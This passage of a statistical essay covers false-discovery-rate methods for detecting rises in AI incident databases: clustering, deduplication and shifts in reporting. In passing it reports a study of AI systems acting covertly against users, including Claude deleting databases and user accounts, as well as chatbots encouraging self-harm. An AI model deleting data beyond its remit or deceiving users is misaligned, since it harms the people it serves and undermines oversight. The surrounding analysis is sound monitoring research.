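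Broad groups help when related harms rise together but hurt when only one rises. Drug-safety researchers face the same problem. EUROmediCAT is a European network that studies birth defects and medicines taken in pregnancy. In *The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases*, Dolk, Damase-Michel and colleagues (2026) warn that grouping unrelated defects may hide the risk of a specific one, because harmful medicines rarely affect every organ system. A flag on a broad group also leaves the analyst to work out which harm has risen. Dandapanthula and Ramdas found a similar tradeoff in simulations, where methods that pool all the data streams usually raised an alarm sooner than methods that identify which streams changed.

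### Double FDR

Double FDR tests broad and narrow categories together. Devan Mehrotra and Joseph Heyse proposed it in 2004 for side effects in clinical trials, which fall naturally into body systems. A later version works as follows:

1. Within each group, calculate each category's adjusted p-value, the lowest level at which Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) would flag it. The smallest of these represents the group.
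2. Apply BH to the groups' p-values.
3. Pool all the categories in the groups that pass, and apply BH to them.

Suppose the four categories in one group have 10, 10, 9 and 4 incidents, and the other 20 categories are unremarkable. Ordinary BH at 0.1 flags the two categories with 10 but misses the one with 9, because its p-value of 0.021 is above its limit of 0.0125. Under double FDR, the group's p-value is 0.0163, just below the limit of 0.0167 for the first of six groups. The third step compares only four categories, so the limit for the third-smallest p-value is 0.075, and the method also flags the category with 9.

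Dolk and colleagues report that double FDR performs better than a single FDR correction and about as well as more complicated Bayesian methods, and they favour it because it is easy to apply. But the third step reuses the p-values that selected the groups, so the standard proof for BH does not cover it. Double FDR also needs the complete list of p-values and has no guarantee under arbitrary dependence. For incident data, it seems better suited to deciding which reports to read first than to publishing a list with a stated error rate.

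### When repeated flags hide false ones

Testing a new hypothesis each month also counts a lasting rise repeatedly. If sexual deepfakes jump to 30 incidents a month and stay there, the null hypothesis for that category is false every month, so a year of monitoring adds 12 true flags for what most readers would consider one finding.

Those flags reduce the number of incidents needed to flag a category in later tests. With equal weights, e-LOND requires 18 incidents at test 288 if there are no earlier flags and 14 if there are 11 earlier flags. Under r-LOND, the requirement drops from 15 to 13.

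They also make the list look more accurate than it is. Twelve true flags for deepfakes and one false flag for scams give a false discovery proportion of 1/13, or 0.08, within the target of 0.1. Yet one of the two listed categories has not changed. Three lasting surges would produce 36 true flags, so the list could include four false ones and still have a proportion of 0.1. If those four were in different categories, four of the seven listed categories would not have changed.

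This is a form of piggybacking. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) simulated a period with many true effects followed by one with few. The share of false discoveries rose sharply in the second period, even though the FDR over the whole stream stayed under control. The paper also allows "penalty weights", which make some flags count for more than others in the FDR. A low weight for repeat flags would be a natural choice, but would break the guarantee because the proof requires that extra flags never lower a later weight.

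A simpler remedy is to stop testing a category once it has been flagged. For e-LOND, this is equivalent to setting the category's later e-values to zero, which keeps them valid under any dependence. The analyst can resume testing the category in the next year's list with a new baseline. Alternatively, the analyst can run one e-process per category, which avoids the problem because each category then counts at most once.

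### Whether a screen needs a correction

Some researchers argue that a screen needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it only generates hypotheses for others to check, which makes missing a signal worse than raising a false one. *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs* omits a formal correction partly because its analysis is "hypothesis-generating rather than confirmatory". *Pharmacovigilance of Androgen Receptor Pathway Inhibitors in Prostate Cancer* also makes no correction in its main screens.

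The running example gives this argument some support. Suppose two of the 24 categories double for a year. An uncorrected test at 0.05 flags a category in any month with nine or more incidents. Over the year, it produces on average about 10 true flags and 6 false ones, and it has only a 0.2% chance of missing a given doubled category. The Bonferroni test, which requires 13 incidents, has a 45% chance of missing it. If a researcher spends one morning reading about each flag, the uncorrected test wastes about six mornings, which is a small loss for a much lower chance of missing a real increase.

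However, much of that loss comes from discarding evidence each month. An e-process that starts when the rise begins and carries evidence forward has at most about a 3% chance of missing a doubled category over the year, with the FDR still at or below 0.1. It takes longer to flag the category, but an analyst who can tolerate more false flags can shorten the wait with a looser FDR target. A target of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 240 to 48, and the e-process passes it in the third month if the rate stays doubled.

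Testing more categories also produces more false flags for the analyst to read. If the analyst splits a larger database into 24 harms in each of 50 countries, with 4 incidents expected in each combination, the uncorrected test produces about 26 false flags a month.

When reading time is the main concern, it may make more sense to limit how often false flags occur than their share of the list. Halme and Koivunen note that controlling the average run length separately in each stream approximately controls the average number of false alarms across all streams. Dandapanthula and Ramdas offer a version with a firm guarantee, called e-d-Bonferroni, which compares every category's e-detector with the same threshold. For an expected wait of at least 12 months until the first false flag among 24 categories, the threshold is 24 × 12 = 288. In the running example, SR passes it in the fourth month of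 a rise, about two months sooner than under the five-year plan for e-d-BH. The threshold does not depend on how long monitoring lasts, so the analyst can use it indefinitely, but it does not usefully limit the FDR over a long period.

Many drug-safety researchers correct their screens anyway. EUROmediCAT separates signal detection, which generates hypotheses, from signal testing, which checks associations suggested by earlier studies. It corrects for multiple testing in signal detection. Experts then rank the surviving signals by strength, biological plausibility and the existing literature, which Dolk and colleagues consider the most important step after the statistics. *The real-world safety evaluation of the selective NaV1.8 inhibitor suzetrigine* uses BH as its main correction and reports Bonferroni results as a check. *Comparison of safety of lecanemab and donanemab* describes itself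 as exploratory but still applies BH, as a supplement to its usual thresholds. Using BH as a supplement seems a sensible compromise for incident data too, since readers can see both the full list of leads and which ones survive the correction.

A correction does not always remove signals. In *Real-world safety profile of mitotane in adrenocortical carcinoma*, all 75 signals remained significant after BH, but many were based on large counts, such as 192 reports of nausea, so this is weak evidence about categories with only a few incidents.

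Requiring several measures to agree, as the study of cardiac arrhythmias does, can also miss signals. *Assessing the risk of adverse drug events from combining aromatase inhibitors* requires only two of its three measures to agree, to stay sensitive to rare but important side effects. It also applies a Bonferroni correction.

### Misses and severity

A low FDR doesn't show how many real rises a method misses, since a method that never flags anything has an FDR of zero. *Early potential safety signals for gliptins and gliflozins using real-world pharmacy data* reports estimates of both false discoveries and misses for a screen of diabetes drugs. At an estimated FDR of 0.10, the screen listed nine pairs of drugs and side effects, with an estimated sensitivity of 7%. The model estimated that about 46% of the pairs left off the list were real associations. An analyst of incident data could similarly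 simulate rises of different sizes and publish the share that the procedure detects.

FDR also doesn't account for severity. A flag about pricing errors counts as much as one about deaths, whether the flags are true or false. The penalty weights of Ramdas and colleagues can make severe harms count for more, but the guarantee for these weights assumes independent p-values. If the p-values may be arbitrarily dependent, the analyst can instead assign a larger share of the error budget to severe harms in advance.

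Reserving part of the error budget for severe categories can have very little effect on the others, because incidents come in whole numbers. Suppose the analyst reserves a quarter of the year's Bonferroni budget for the two most severe categories. Their monthly tests then have a level of 0.00104, which lowers the number of incidents needed to flag either category from 13 to 12 and raises the monthly chance of detecting a doubled rate from 6% to 11%. The other 22 categories have a level of 0.00028 and still need 13 incidents.

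## When incidents are not independent of one another

An FDR guarantee under arbitrary dependence allows for any dependence between tests, but not for dependence between the incidents within one test. If a single cause tends to produce several incidents in the same category, that category's p-value or e-value is invalid, and no FDR procedure can correct it.

### Dependence between tests and within a test

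Suppose a new voice-cloning tool leads to one scam and one privacy incident in the same month. The two counts rise together, but each category gains only one incident, so both p-values remain valid. The r-LOND, e-LOND and e-BH procedures all keep their guarantees.

Now suppose the tool leads to three scams instead. Only one category is affected, so the tests may be independent. But the three scams have one cause, and the Poisson test counts them as three separate pieces of evidence that the rate has risen.

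The FDR bound for e-LOND and e-BH requires each unchanged category's e-value to have a mean of at most 1. If each mean were 207, the bound at a target of 0.1 would be 20.7, which is useless because the FDR can never exceed 1.

### Clusters of three

A mean of 207 is what the running example gives if the 4 expected incidents a month arrive in clusters of three. The number of clusters, *N*, then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4/3, and the number of incidents is 3*N*. A count of 11 or more requires at least four clusters, which has a probability of

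1 − e^(−4/3) (1 + 4/3 + 8/9 + 32/81) ≈ 0.046.

The Poisson test reports 0.0028, about a sixteenth of the true figure. The e-value for a doubled rate does worse. Its expected value under the null is

E[2^(3N)] e^(−4) = e^((4/3)(8 − 1)) e^(−4) = e^(16/3) ≈ 207.

This mean exaggerates the practical damage. About three-quarters of it comes from months with 27 or more incidents, which would occur about once in 90,000 months. The actual error rates, shown in the table, are more informative. They apply when no category has changed, incidents arrive in clusters of three, and the clusters are independent across categories and months. Because no category has changed, every flag is false, so the FDR is the chance of at least one flag.

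| Procedure | Promised FDR | Actual FDR |
|---|---|---|
| e-BH on one month's 24 categories | At most 10% | 25% |
| Stopped e-BH, reporting at the first flag or after six months | At most 10% | At least 73% |
| Bonferroni on 288 monthly tests | At most 10% | 97% |

If incidents were independent, the one-month e-BH figure would be 0.2%. Stopped e-BH performs badly because it checks the evidence every month. A clustered category has a 5.3% chance of reaching the threshold of 240 within six months, whereas the bound from Ville's inequality is 0.4%. The Bonferroni test requires 13 incidents, which five clusters are now enough to produce. An unchanged category has a 1.2% chance of reaching that count each month, so the analyst should expect 3.4 false flags a year.

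### Where clusters come from

Duplicate entries are the most obvious source of dependence. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), includes a case study of chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. In the OECD's monitor, AIM, a language model found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories, which describe a general pattern instead of one event, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

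We can compare the two years with the conditional test used earlier for estimated baselines, in which each entry is equally likely to fall in either year. The p-value is about 10⁻¹⁵ for the raw entries and 0.31 for the cleaned cases, so the cleaned cases give no evidence of a rise.

The AIID has fewer duplicates, but some of its entries cover very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues found 2 matching entries for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six describe individual cases, three describe safety tests and three are composites. Together they cover an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms, nearly all of them in two of the composites, one of which is based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. An analyst who counted harms instead of incidents would therefore see at least a 5,000-fold increase. Comparing the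 number of entries in the two years gives a p-value of 0.0065 when all entries are included and 0.14 when only individual cases are.

A faulty system can also cause many separate incidents. Paeth and colleagues note that the AIID has multiple entries for crashes involving the same vehicle models and systems, often with no technical details to tell them apart. Coding agents provide a more recent example. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected posts on X about AI systems that appeared to act covertly or against their users' wishes. Between December 2025 and March 2026, six users reported that Anthropic's Claude had deleted different things, including a database, user accounts and a downloads folder. An editor would be right to record these as six separate incidents, but if the same weakness in the model caused them, they are not statistically independent.

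Incidents of deliberate misuse can cluster in the same way. A disinformation campaign produces many items from one plan, and a scammer may copy a method that worked for someone else. Paeth and colleagues describe both AIID entries for broad Russian disinformation campaigns and a separate entry for one deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady.

Even unrelated incidents can enter the database in batches. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, by Agarwal and Nene (2025), reports that the seven largest submitters accounted for more than 70% of the AIID's 657 incidents in May 2024, although one of the seven is a pooled category for anonymous submitters. If a large submitter saves up articles on a subject and submits them together, the monthly count will vary more than a Poisson count would, even if the submitter's yearly total never changes.

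### How editors decide what to merge

AIID editors add later sources about the same event to the existing incident. If a new event resembles an old one, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to consider whether it is a "variant", which involves the same system and has substantially similar causes and harms. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, introduced variants because they expected generative models to cause a steep increase in incidents and wanted to collect many examples of inputs that had led to harm. Editors may still create a full incident if filing the event as a variant would obscure differences in actors, places or consequences. If the system is unknown or the mechanism differs, they usually link the two records as "related incidents".

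A coordinated campaign may be one incident if it has the same actors, tools, targets and objective. Editors usually prefer separate incidents when sources document distinct victims, dates or countries. The same report may support records of both a campaign and one of its episodes, but Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create episodes "merely to multiply records". Studies that report only a general pattern count as issues, not incidents.

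These rules make the database easier to search, but they don't produce independent counts. A campaign and one of its episodes may add two incidents to the same category in the same month. An analyst can use the links between related incidents to find possible clusters.

### Matching reports by software

In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) trained language models to rank existing AIID incidents by their similarity to a new report. Their best model put the correct incident among the top three for 98% of 475 test reports, compared with 58% for a standard keyword method. This would save editors time, but the model does not decide whether a report describes a new event, which determines how many incidents are counted.

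*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) attempts to group news articles by the incident they describe. For each article, the software finds up to 300 similar ones, and a classifier predicts whether each pair describes the same incident. An article joins a group only if the classifier matches it to every article already there. On a test set with 351 known incidents, this produced 476 groups, or 1.36 per incident.

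The software probably splits widely covered events more often than obscure ones, and the pieces would then form clusters. If it split incidents at a constant rate, the baseline would rise by the same factor as the average count, which would then cause no false alarms.

A looser rule causes the opposite problem, merging reports of separate incidents. When Zhang, Ye and colleagues let matches form chains, so that A and C joined the same group if each matched B, they got one group of more than 260,000 reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale. Their software reduced 895 posts to 690 incidents and correctly combined 112 posts about one agent's deletion of emails. But it also merged the six separate deletions by Claude, because a chain of matches connected events up to 67 days apart. After checking all groups of three or more posts by hand, the researchers counted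 698 incidents.

Splitting one incident into several records poses a greater risk of false alarms than merging distinct incidents, because it inflates the incident count. Merging mostly hides real increases, but it can also cause false alarms if the software merged incidents more often in the baseline period than it does now.

### How much clustering remains

Correctly merging reports of the same incident removes much of the dependence. Zhang, Ye and colleagues found an average of 4.87 reports per group, with a standard deviation of 8.99. If groups arrive independently and each has *M* reports, the variance of the total number of reports divided by its mean is E[M²]/E[M]. That ratio is about 21 here, compared with 1 for a Poisson count. An analyst who counted reports as if they were independent incidents would raise many false alarms.

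After merging, the remaining dependence may be mild in some categories. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 75 self-driving incidents, drawn from 565 reports, over 128 months. If the incidents were independent and occurred at a steady rate, about 56% of months would be expected to have none, and 57% actually had none. If all the incidents had come in clusters of three within a month, the expected share would have been about 82%.

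This result is only partly reassuring, because the share of empty months provides little information about the rare, large clusters that cause extreme counts. Self-driving crashes are also easier to separate from one another than scams or disinformation, so the result may not hold for other categories.

### What the procedures do allow

Several common features of incident data create dependence only between tests. Procedures that allow arbitrary dependence can handle these without any repair.

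An incident can belong to several categories. If editors label a deepfake scam as both fraud and misinformation, each category's count rises by one. But adding the counts of two subcategories to get a total for a broader one would count that scam twice, creating a cluster of two within a single test. Counting distinct incidents avoids this.

These procedures also work when shares must add up to one. But the share test assumes that incidents fall into categories independently, so a cluster of three related scams makes its p-value too small as well.

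Shocks that affect several categories at once are harder to classify. If a new tool causes at most one incident in each category, it creates dependence only between tests. But if the shock raises rates for a whole month, each category's rate might be 6 in half of all months and 2 in the rest. The average is still 4, but the chance of 11 or more incidents is 0.021 instead of 0.0028, and the e-value's mean is 3.8. The procedures can handle categories rising together, but not the extra variation in each count.

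How the analyst defines the hypotheses can also determine whether dependence falls within a test. Suppose each cause produces one incident a month for three months. Each monthly count still follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, so r-LOND can treat the months as 288 dependent tests. An e-process combines the months into one test, which the same pattern invalidates. Each monthly e-value has a mean of 1, but the product of three consecutive ones has a mean of about 2,980.

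### Counting clusters instead of incidents

The simplest fix is to treat each cluster as one event. The analyst needs a written rule for what counts as a cluster, such as "same system and same type of failure within the month", and must apply it to the baseline too. In the example, the baseline becomes 4/3 clusters a month, and four clusters have a p-value of 0.046. The e-value for a doubled rate of clusters is 2^N e^(−4/3), where N is the number of clusters, so four clusters give 4.2.

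When the test counts clusters of related incidents, a flag indicates a rise in the number of clusters, not necessarily in the number of incidents. If each faulty model begins to cause ten incidents instead of three, the number of incidents more than triples while the number of clusters stays the same, so the test would miss a rise that most readers would want to know about.

### Using a negative binomial null

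Another option is to keep counting incidents but allow for more variation. A negative binomial distribution with mean μ has a variance of μ + μ²/*k*, where smaller values of *k* mean more clustering. Counts in clusters of three have a mean of 4 and a variance of 12, which gives *k* = 2. The p-value for *n* or more incidents is then

(2/3)^n (1 + n/3),

or 0.054 for 11 incidents. This is close to the true 0.046 and slightly cautious. The likelihood ratio for a doubled mean with the same *k* is 0.36 × 1.2^x, which gives an e-value of 2.7.

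Abraham and colleagues already use negative binomial regression for deepfake incidents, but *k* is hard to estimate. Even if monthly counts were roughly normal with a true variance of 12, a year of data would often give a variance estimate as low as 5 or as high as 21. An analyst who underestimates the variance will again raise too many false alarms. The e-value also depends on how incidents cluster. With *k* = 2, its mean is 0.95 for clusters of three but 2.9 for clusters of ten, even though the average number of incidents is the same.

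### Resampling past months

An analyst can avoid choosing a distribution by comparing the current month with real past months. If the months are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, a valid p-value is

(1 + number of past months with a count at least as high) / (1 + number of past months).

This works for any kind of clustering within a month. But with 12 past months, the p-value can't be lower than 1/13. Flagging one of 24 categories with a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 1/240, which takes almost 20 years of monthly data.

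Block resampling gives smaller p-values from the same record. The analyst builds thousands of artificial months by drawing four whole weeks at random from the past year, then checks how often they reach the current count. Drawing whole weeks keeps together most clusters that last less than a week. The result is approximate, and no artificial month can contain more than four times as many incidents as the busiest past week. A p-value of 0.0001 from this method therefore depends heavily on whether the past year included a large cluster.

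Another e-value, which assumes the months are exchangeable, divides the current month's count by the average over all the months, including the current one. With 11 incidents this month and 48 in the previous 12 months, it equals 11/(59/13), or about 2.4. Its mean is exactly 1 however the incidents cluster within each month, but it cannot exceed 13, so it could not flag one of 24 categories by itself.

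### An e-value for a wider null

If the analyst can put an upper limit on cluster size, there is a simple e-value that does not require knowing the sizes themselves. Suppose that clusters arrive independently, that none has more than *m* incidents, and that the expected number of incidents is at most 4 a month. Then the *m*th root of the ordinary e-value,

(2^x e^(−4))^(1/m),

is valid for any mixture of cluster sizes up to *m*.

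To see why, let λ_j be the expected number of clusters with *j* incidents. For a Poisson number of clusters of each size,

E[2^(X/m)] = exp(Σ λ_j (2^(j/m) − 1)).

Because 2^y is convex, it lies below the straight line between its values at 0 and 1, so 2^(j/m) − 1 is at most *j*/*m* whenever *j* is no larger than *m*. The exponent is therefore at most Σ *j*λ_j/*m*. This sum is the expected number of incidents divided by *m*, which is at most 4/*m*. Multiplying by e^(−4/m) makes the mean at most 1.

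In the running example with *m* = 3, the e-value for 11 incidents falls from 37.5 to its cube root, 3.3. The next table compares this result with the other methods. Its last column shows how many incidents in a single month would flag one category out of 24 at a target of 0.1, using Bonferroni for p-values and e-BH for e-values.

| Method | Result for 11 incidents | Incidents required |
|---|---|---|
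| Poisson p-value, ignoring clusters | 0.0028 | 11 |
| Cluster count, p-value | 0.046 | 18, in six clusters |
| Negative binomial p-value | 0.054 | 19 |
| Doubled-rate e-value, ignoring clusters | 37.5 | 14 |
| Cube root of that e-value | 3.3 | 30 |
| Negative binomial e-value | 2.7 | 36 |

Taking the cube root greatly weakens the evidence from a single month, but evidence can still accumulate over time. If the rate doubles to a steady 8 incidents a month when monitoring begins, the repaired e-process passes 240 in the 11th month, compared with the 4th for the original. With this repair, stopped e-BH regains its 10% guarantee, provided that each cluster falls entirely within one month and that the e-processes are valid for stopping rules that use every category's history. If clusters spread over several months, the root is still an e-value on any date fixed in advance, but not necessarily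 on a date the analyst chooses after seeing the data.

The analyst has to choose *m* before testing, and the *m*th root must allow for the largest plausible cluster. Averaging over several values of *m*, as with different alternatives, would not work, because an average that included the ordinary e-value would have much too high a mean if incidents came in threes. The delay grows in proportion to *m*, so with *m* = 10 the same doubling would take 36 months to flag. Merging duplicates carefully is probably more useful than making the test very cautious, because every duplicate removed allows a smaller *m*.

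## When reporting changes but harm does not

A category's incident count can rise because people use AI systems more, because each use does more harm, or because a larger share of the harm reaches the database. Any of the three can cause a test of the recorded rate to flag the category. An analyst can therefore control the FDR for recorded rates even when harm has not risen in any flagged category.

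### Three factors in every count

We can write a category's recorded rate as a product:

recorded rate = use × harm per use × probability of being recorded.

Suppose people use a type of AI system a million times a month, 400 of those uses cause harm, and 1% of the harmful events enter the database. The recorded rate is then 4 a month. It rises to 6 if use grows by half, if harm per use grows by half, or if the database records 1.5% of harmful events, and the count alone does not show which of these happened. Abraham and colleagues start from the same three factors and expect that, unless analysts do a great deal of work to put incident reports in context, the reports will convince people that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common.

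False flags come from changes in the recording probability. A constant probability, even a low one, doesn't cause them because it lowers the baseline and the current count by the same proportion. A low probability does make real rises harder to detect, because small counts carry little information.

### When recording grows by half

Suppose press attention raises the recording probability by half in all 24 categories, while use and harm per use stay the same. Each category then receives an average of 6 incidents a month. All flags are true as claims about the recorded rate, which gives an FDR of zero, but false as claims about harm, which gives an FDR equal to the chance of raising at least one flag.

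That chance approaches 1. With the e-process for a doubled rate, a month with *x* incidents adds *x* log 2 − 4 to the logarithm of the e-process. At 6 incidents a month, the average addition is

6 × 0.693 − 4 ≈ 0.16.

The monthly additions vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.7, but their average is positive, so every e-process eventually passes any threshold and e-BH flags every category. The first flags come much sooner. After four months, an e-process reaches 240 if its category has had at least 31 incidents. A category that averages 6 incidents a month has a 9.6% chance of this. If the 24 categories are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one has reached 240 at that point.

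The average addition is zero at about 5.8 incidents a month, so a 50% rise in recording is only just enough to make a flag certain in the long run. An e-process for a 1.5-fold rise is more sensitive to small increases in harm, so a 23% rise in recording is enough to trigger a false flag. Fresh monthly tests are also affected by changes in recording. After a 50% rise, the Bonferroni test that requires 13 incidents would raise about 2.5 flags a year, compared with 0.08 if recording had not changed.

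A short burst of attention has a limited effect on the FDR bound. At a rate of 6, a category's monthly e-value has a mean of e², or 7.4, instead of at most 1. If this happens to one category for one month, the bound on the FDR of e-BH rises from 0.1 to 0.127. But the means multiply across months in an e-process, so after three months of extra attention to that one category, the bound is above 1 and no longer limits the FDR.

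### From a harm to an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database:

1. The harm occurs and someone can detect it.
2. Someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

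The recording probability is the product of the six pass rates, so small changes in them compound. If every filter's pass rate rises from 80% to 86%, the share of harms that reach the database rises from 26% to 40%, an increase of more than half.

Sudden, dramatic and novel harms to English-speaking consumers are the most likely to reach an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a chatbot in the United States whose shocking reply goes viral and draws a public statement from the company. Algorithmic bias that surfaces through lawsuits has a moderate chance of being recorded, and slow, diffuse harms have the lowest. If a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, the people affected may not have the money to sue, and journalists may not notice.

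Publicity can change several filters at once, and the database can generate some of that publicity. Abraham and colleagues recount that the AIID called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a study. Readers of such a story may be quicker to suspect AI in the next scam they see, and editors may be quicker to commission an article about it.

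Drug-safety researchers call this notoriety bias. In their review, Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a "ripple effect" from one drug to related drugs. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn, reports of muscle breakdown also rose for other statins. A lawsuit over one chatbot could similarly bring in reports about its competitors. However, the review adds that recent studies consider this bias less important for signal detection than earlier work did, so an analyst should not assume that every headline produces a surge in reports.

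### Late entries and revised dates

Recording can also change abruptly because of how editors work. If a search through old coverage adds seven late scam entries in one month, they multiply the scam e-process by 2⁷, or 128, and that factor stays in the product.

Counts by event date have no such jump, but they are incomplete until late reports arrive. Abraham and colleagues found that reporting delays for self-driving incidents averaged 170 days. The distribution they fitted has a median of about 17 days and a very long tail, so 41% of incidents would still be missing after 30 days and 12% after a year. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was one day.

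An analyst can allow for missing incidents by lowering the expected count, a form of what epidemiologists call nowcasting. With the self-driving delays, the expected count for a month that ended 30 days ago would be 59% of 4, or about 2.4. This works only while delays stay the same. If editors speed up and 88% of incidents arrive within 30 days, the count will average 3.5, which will look like a 50% rise in incidents.

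Revised dates cause a smaller problem of the same kind. If an editor corrects an event date from the last month of the baseline period to the first month of monitoring, the e-process doubles and the baseline loses an incident. The running example avoids this by using entry dates, which do not change. An analyst who prefers event dates can save a copy of the database each month and calculate every published result from the saved copies.

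### Changes of classifier

Automated labels can change without anyone editing the database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool that classifies AIID reports for MIT's tracker. The tool then used the latest version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, so a new release could have changed the labels. In spot checks, the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. An analyst who counts only incidents above a severity cutoff would see a jump if a new model rated borderline cases one point higher.

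The categories change too. Mylius listed 23 subdomains of risk and 10 types of harm in April 2025, and by June 2026 the tracker had 24 subdomains and 13 types of harm. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, because categories need revision to stay meaningful as the technology changes, but continual revision makes counts from different years hard to compare.

Suppose a new model labels as fraud two incidents a month that the old model would have labeled misinformation. Fraud rises from 4 to 6, as it would if recording rose by 50%. Misinformation falls from 4 to 2, so a real doubling would only bring it back to 4. Mengesha and colleagues log the exact model used for each run, so an analyst can at least find the date of such a change. Their model agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, but they tested only one model in one run, so they could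 not say how stable its labels are.

### New reporting laws

Three laws require companies to report AI incidents to authorities. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Most high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 | No duty to publish reports |
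| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In effect since January 2026 | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | No duty to publish reports |

The European dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a later chapter, so its starting date is less clear. But the delayed sections include the rules that define a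 high-risk system, so the duty will probably have little effect before December 2027.

The American laws cover few events. New York adopted California's definition of a "critical safety incident", according to Sidhu and colleagues. The definition includes deaths or injuries from loss of control of a frontier model, and deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and that even legislators may receive redacted versions. California must begin publishing yearly summaries by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. New York has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and IRMI reports that the public will also be able to use the state's reporting channel.

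These laws are therefore unlikely to add many incidents to public databases soon. The yearly summaries could still prompt a batch of articles about loss of control or deception each January, so an analyst should expect a jump in those categories. Incident counts would shift more if an authority published individual reports and editors began adding them to the databases.

Reporting changes with a known date are the easiest to handle. The analyst can start a new baseline from that date, though the test will be weaker until enough months have passed. For a single disrupted month, the analyst can decide in advance to set every e-value to 1, which leaves the e-processes unchanged. Unannounced changes are more dangerous because an e-detector detects a sudden rise in recording just as quickly as a rise in harm.

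### Self-driving incidents compared with mandatory reports

Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025 with a better record, the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. These companies must report every collision within ten days, as well as the number of miles their cars drive, or face penalties. The AIID had at most 4 incidents in any month, whereas the state recorded as many as 22 collisions.

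They sorted each month of each series into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", based on the level of incidents and the recent trend. The two series agreed in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

The monthly counts in the AIID and the state data also had a correlation of only 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for reporting delays raised it to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant. An algorithm for detecting abrupt changes found three in the AIID and five in the state data, of which two coincided.

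This is strong evidence against reading trends in self-driving safety from the AIID alone, but the kappa slightly understates the agreement between the AIID and the state data. The AIID had no incidents in 54% of months, which put those months in a phase that never occurs in the state data. In the remaining months, the two sources agreed about a third of the time, compared with roughly a fifth expected by chance. The two sources also cover different events. The AIID series appears to include Tesla crashes under human supervision and some incidents outside California, while the state's figures come from its own testing programme.

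The mileage figures show why incident counts need to be adjusted for use. Between December 2020 and November 2024, AIID incident counts were flat while incidents per million miles tended to fall, although the decline was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can do better than the algorithms by reading the reports. From the AIID alone, they identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, the expansion of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Their claim seems plausible, but they already knew this history, so a fair test would use experts who did not.

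### Deepfakes without an outside check

No authority counts deepfakes, so in their other case study Abraham and colleagues estimated use and attention indirectly. They fitted a negative binomial regression to monthly counts of 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They estimated use from the number of GitHub users who had starred eight open-source deepfake tools, halving the weight of each star every 24 months, and attention from Google searches for "deepfake". They then looked for abrupt changes in what the regression left unexplained.

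The algorithm found a shift in March 2022, after which the adjusted signal stayed above its average for 43 months. The raw counts did not surge until 2023. The shift still appeared with different values for the half-life, the assumed variability and the algorithm's settings.

Those checks vary the settings but keep the same two proxies, both of which are weak. GitHub stars come mostly from developers and miss commercial apps. Searches for "deepfake" may rise because deepfakes are doing more harm, in which case adjusting for them removes part of the signal. Abraham and colleagues link the shift to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appear to date from 2023, a year too late to explain it. The result is a reason to look more closely at 2022, but it does not establish that harm per use rose then.

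### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues separately estimate harm and use, which they call "exposure" and define as the number of opportunities for harm to occur. They then compare how fast each has grown between two periods. If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per use is rising. This comparison cancels out biases that stay the same in both periods, but not changes in recording.

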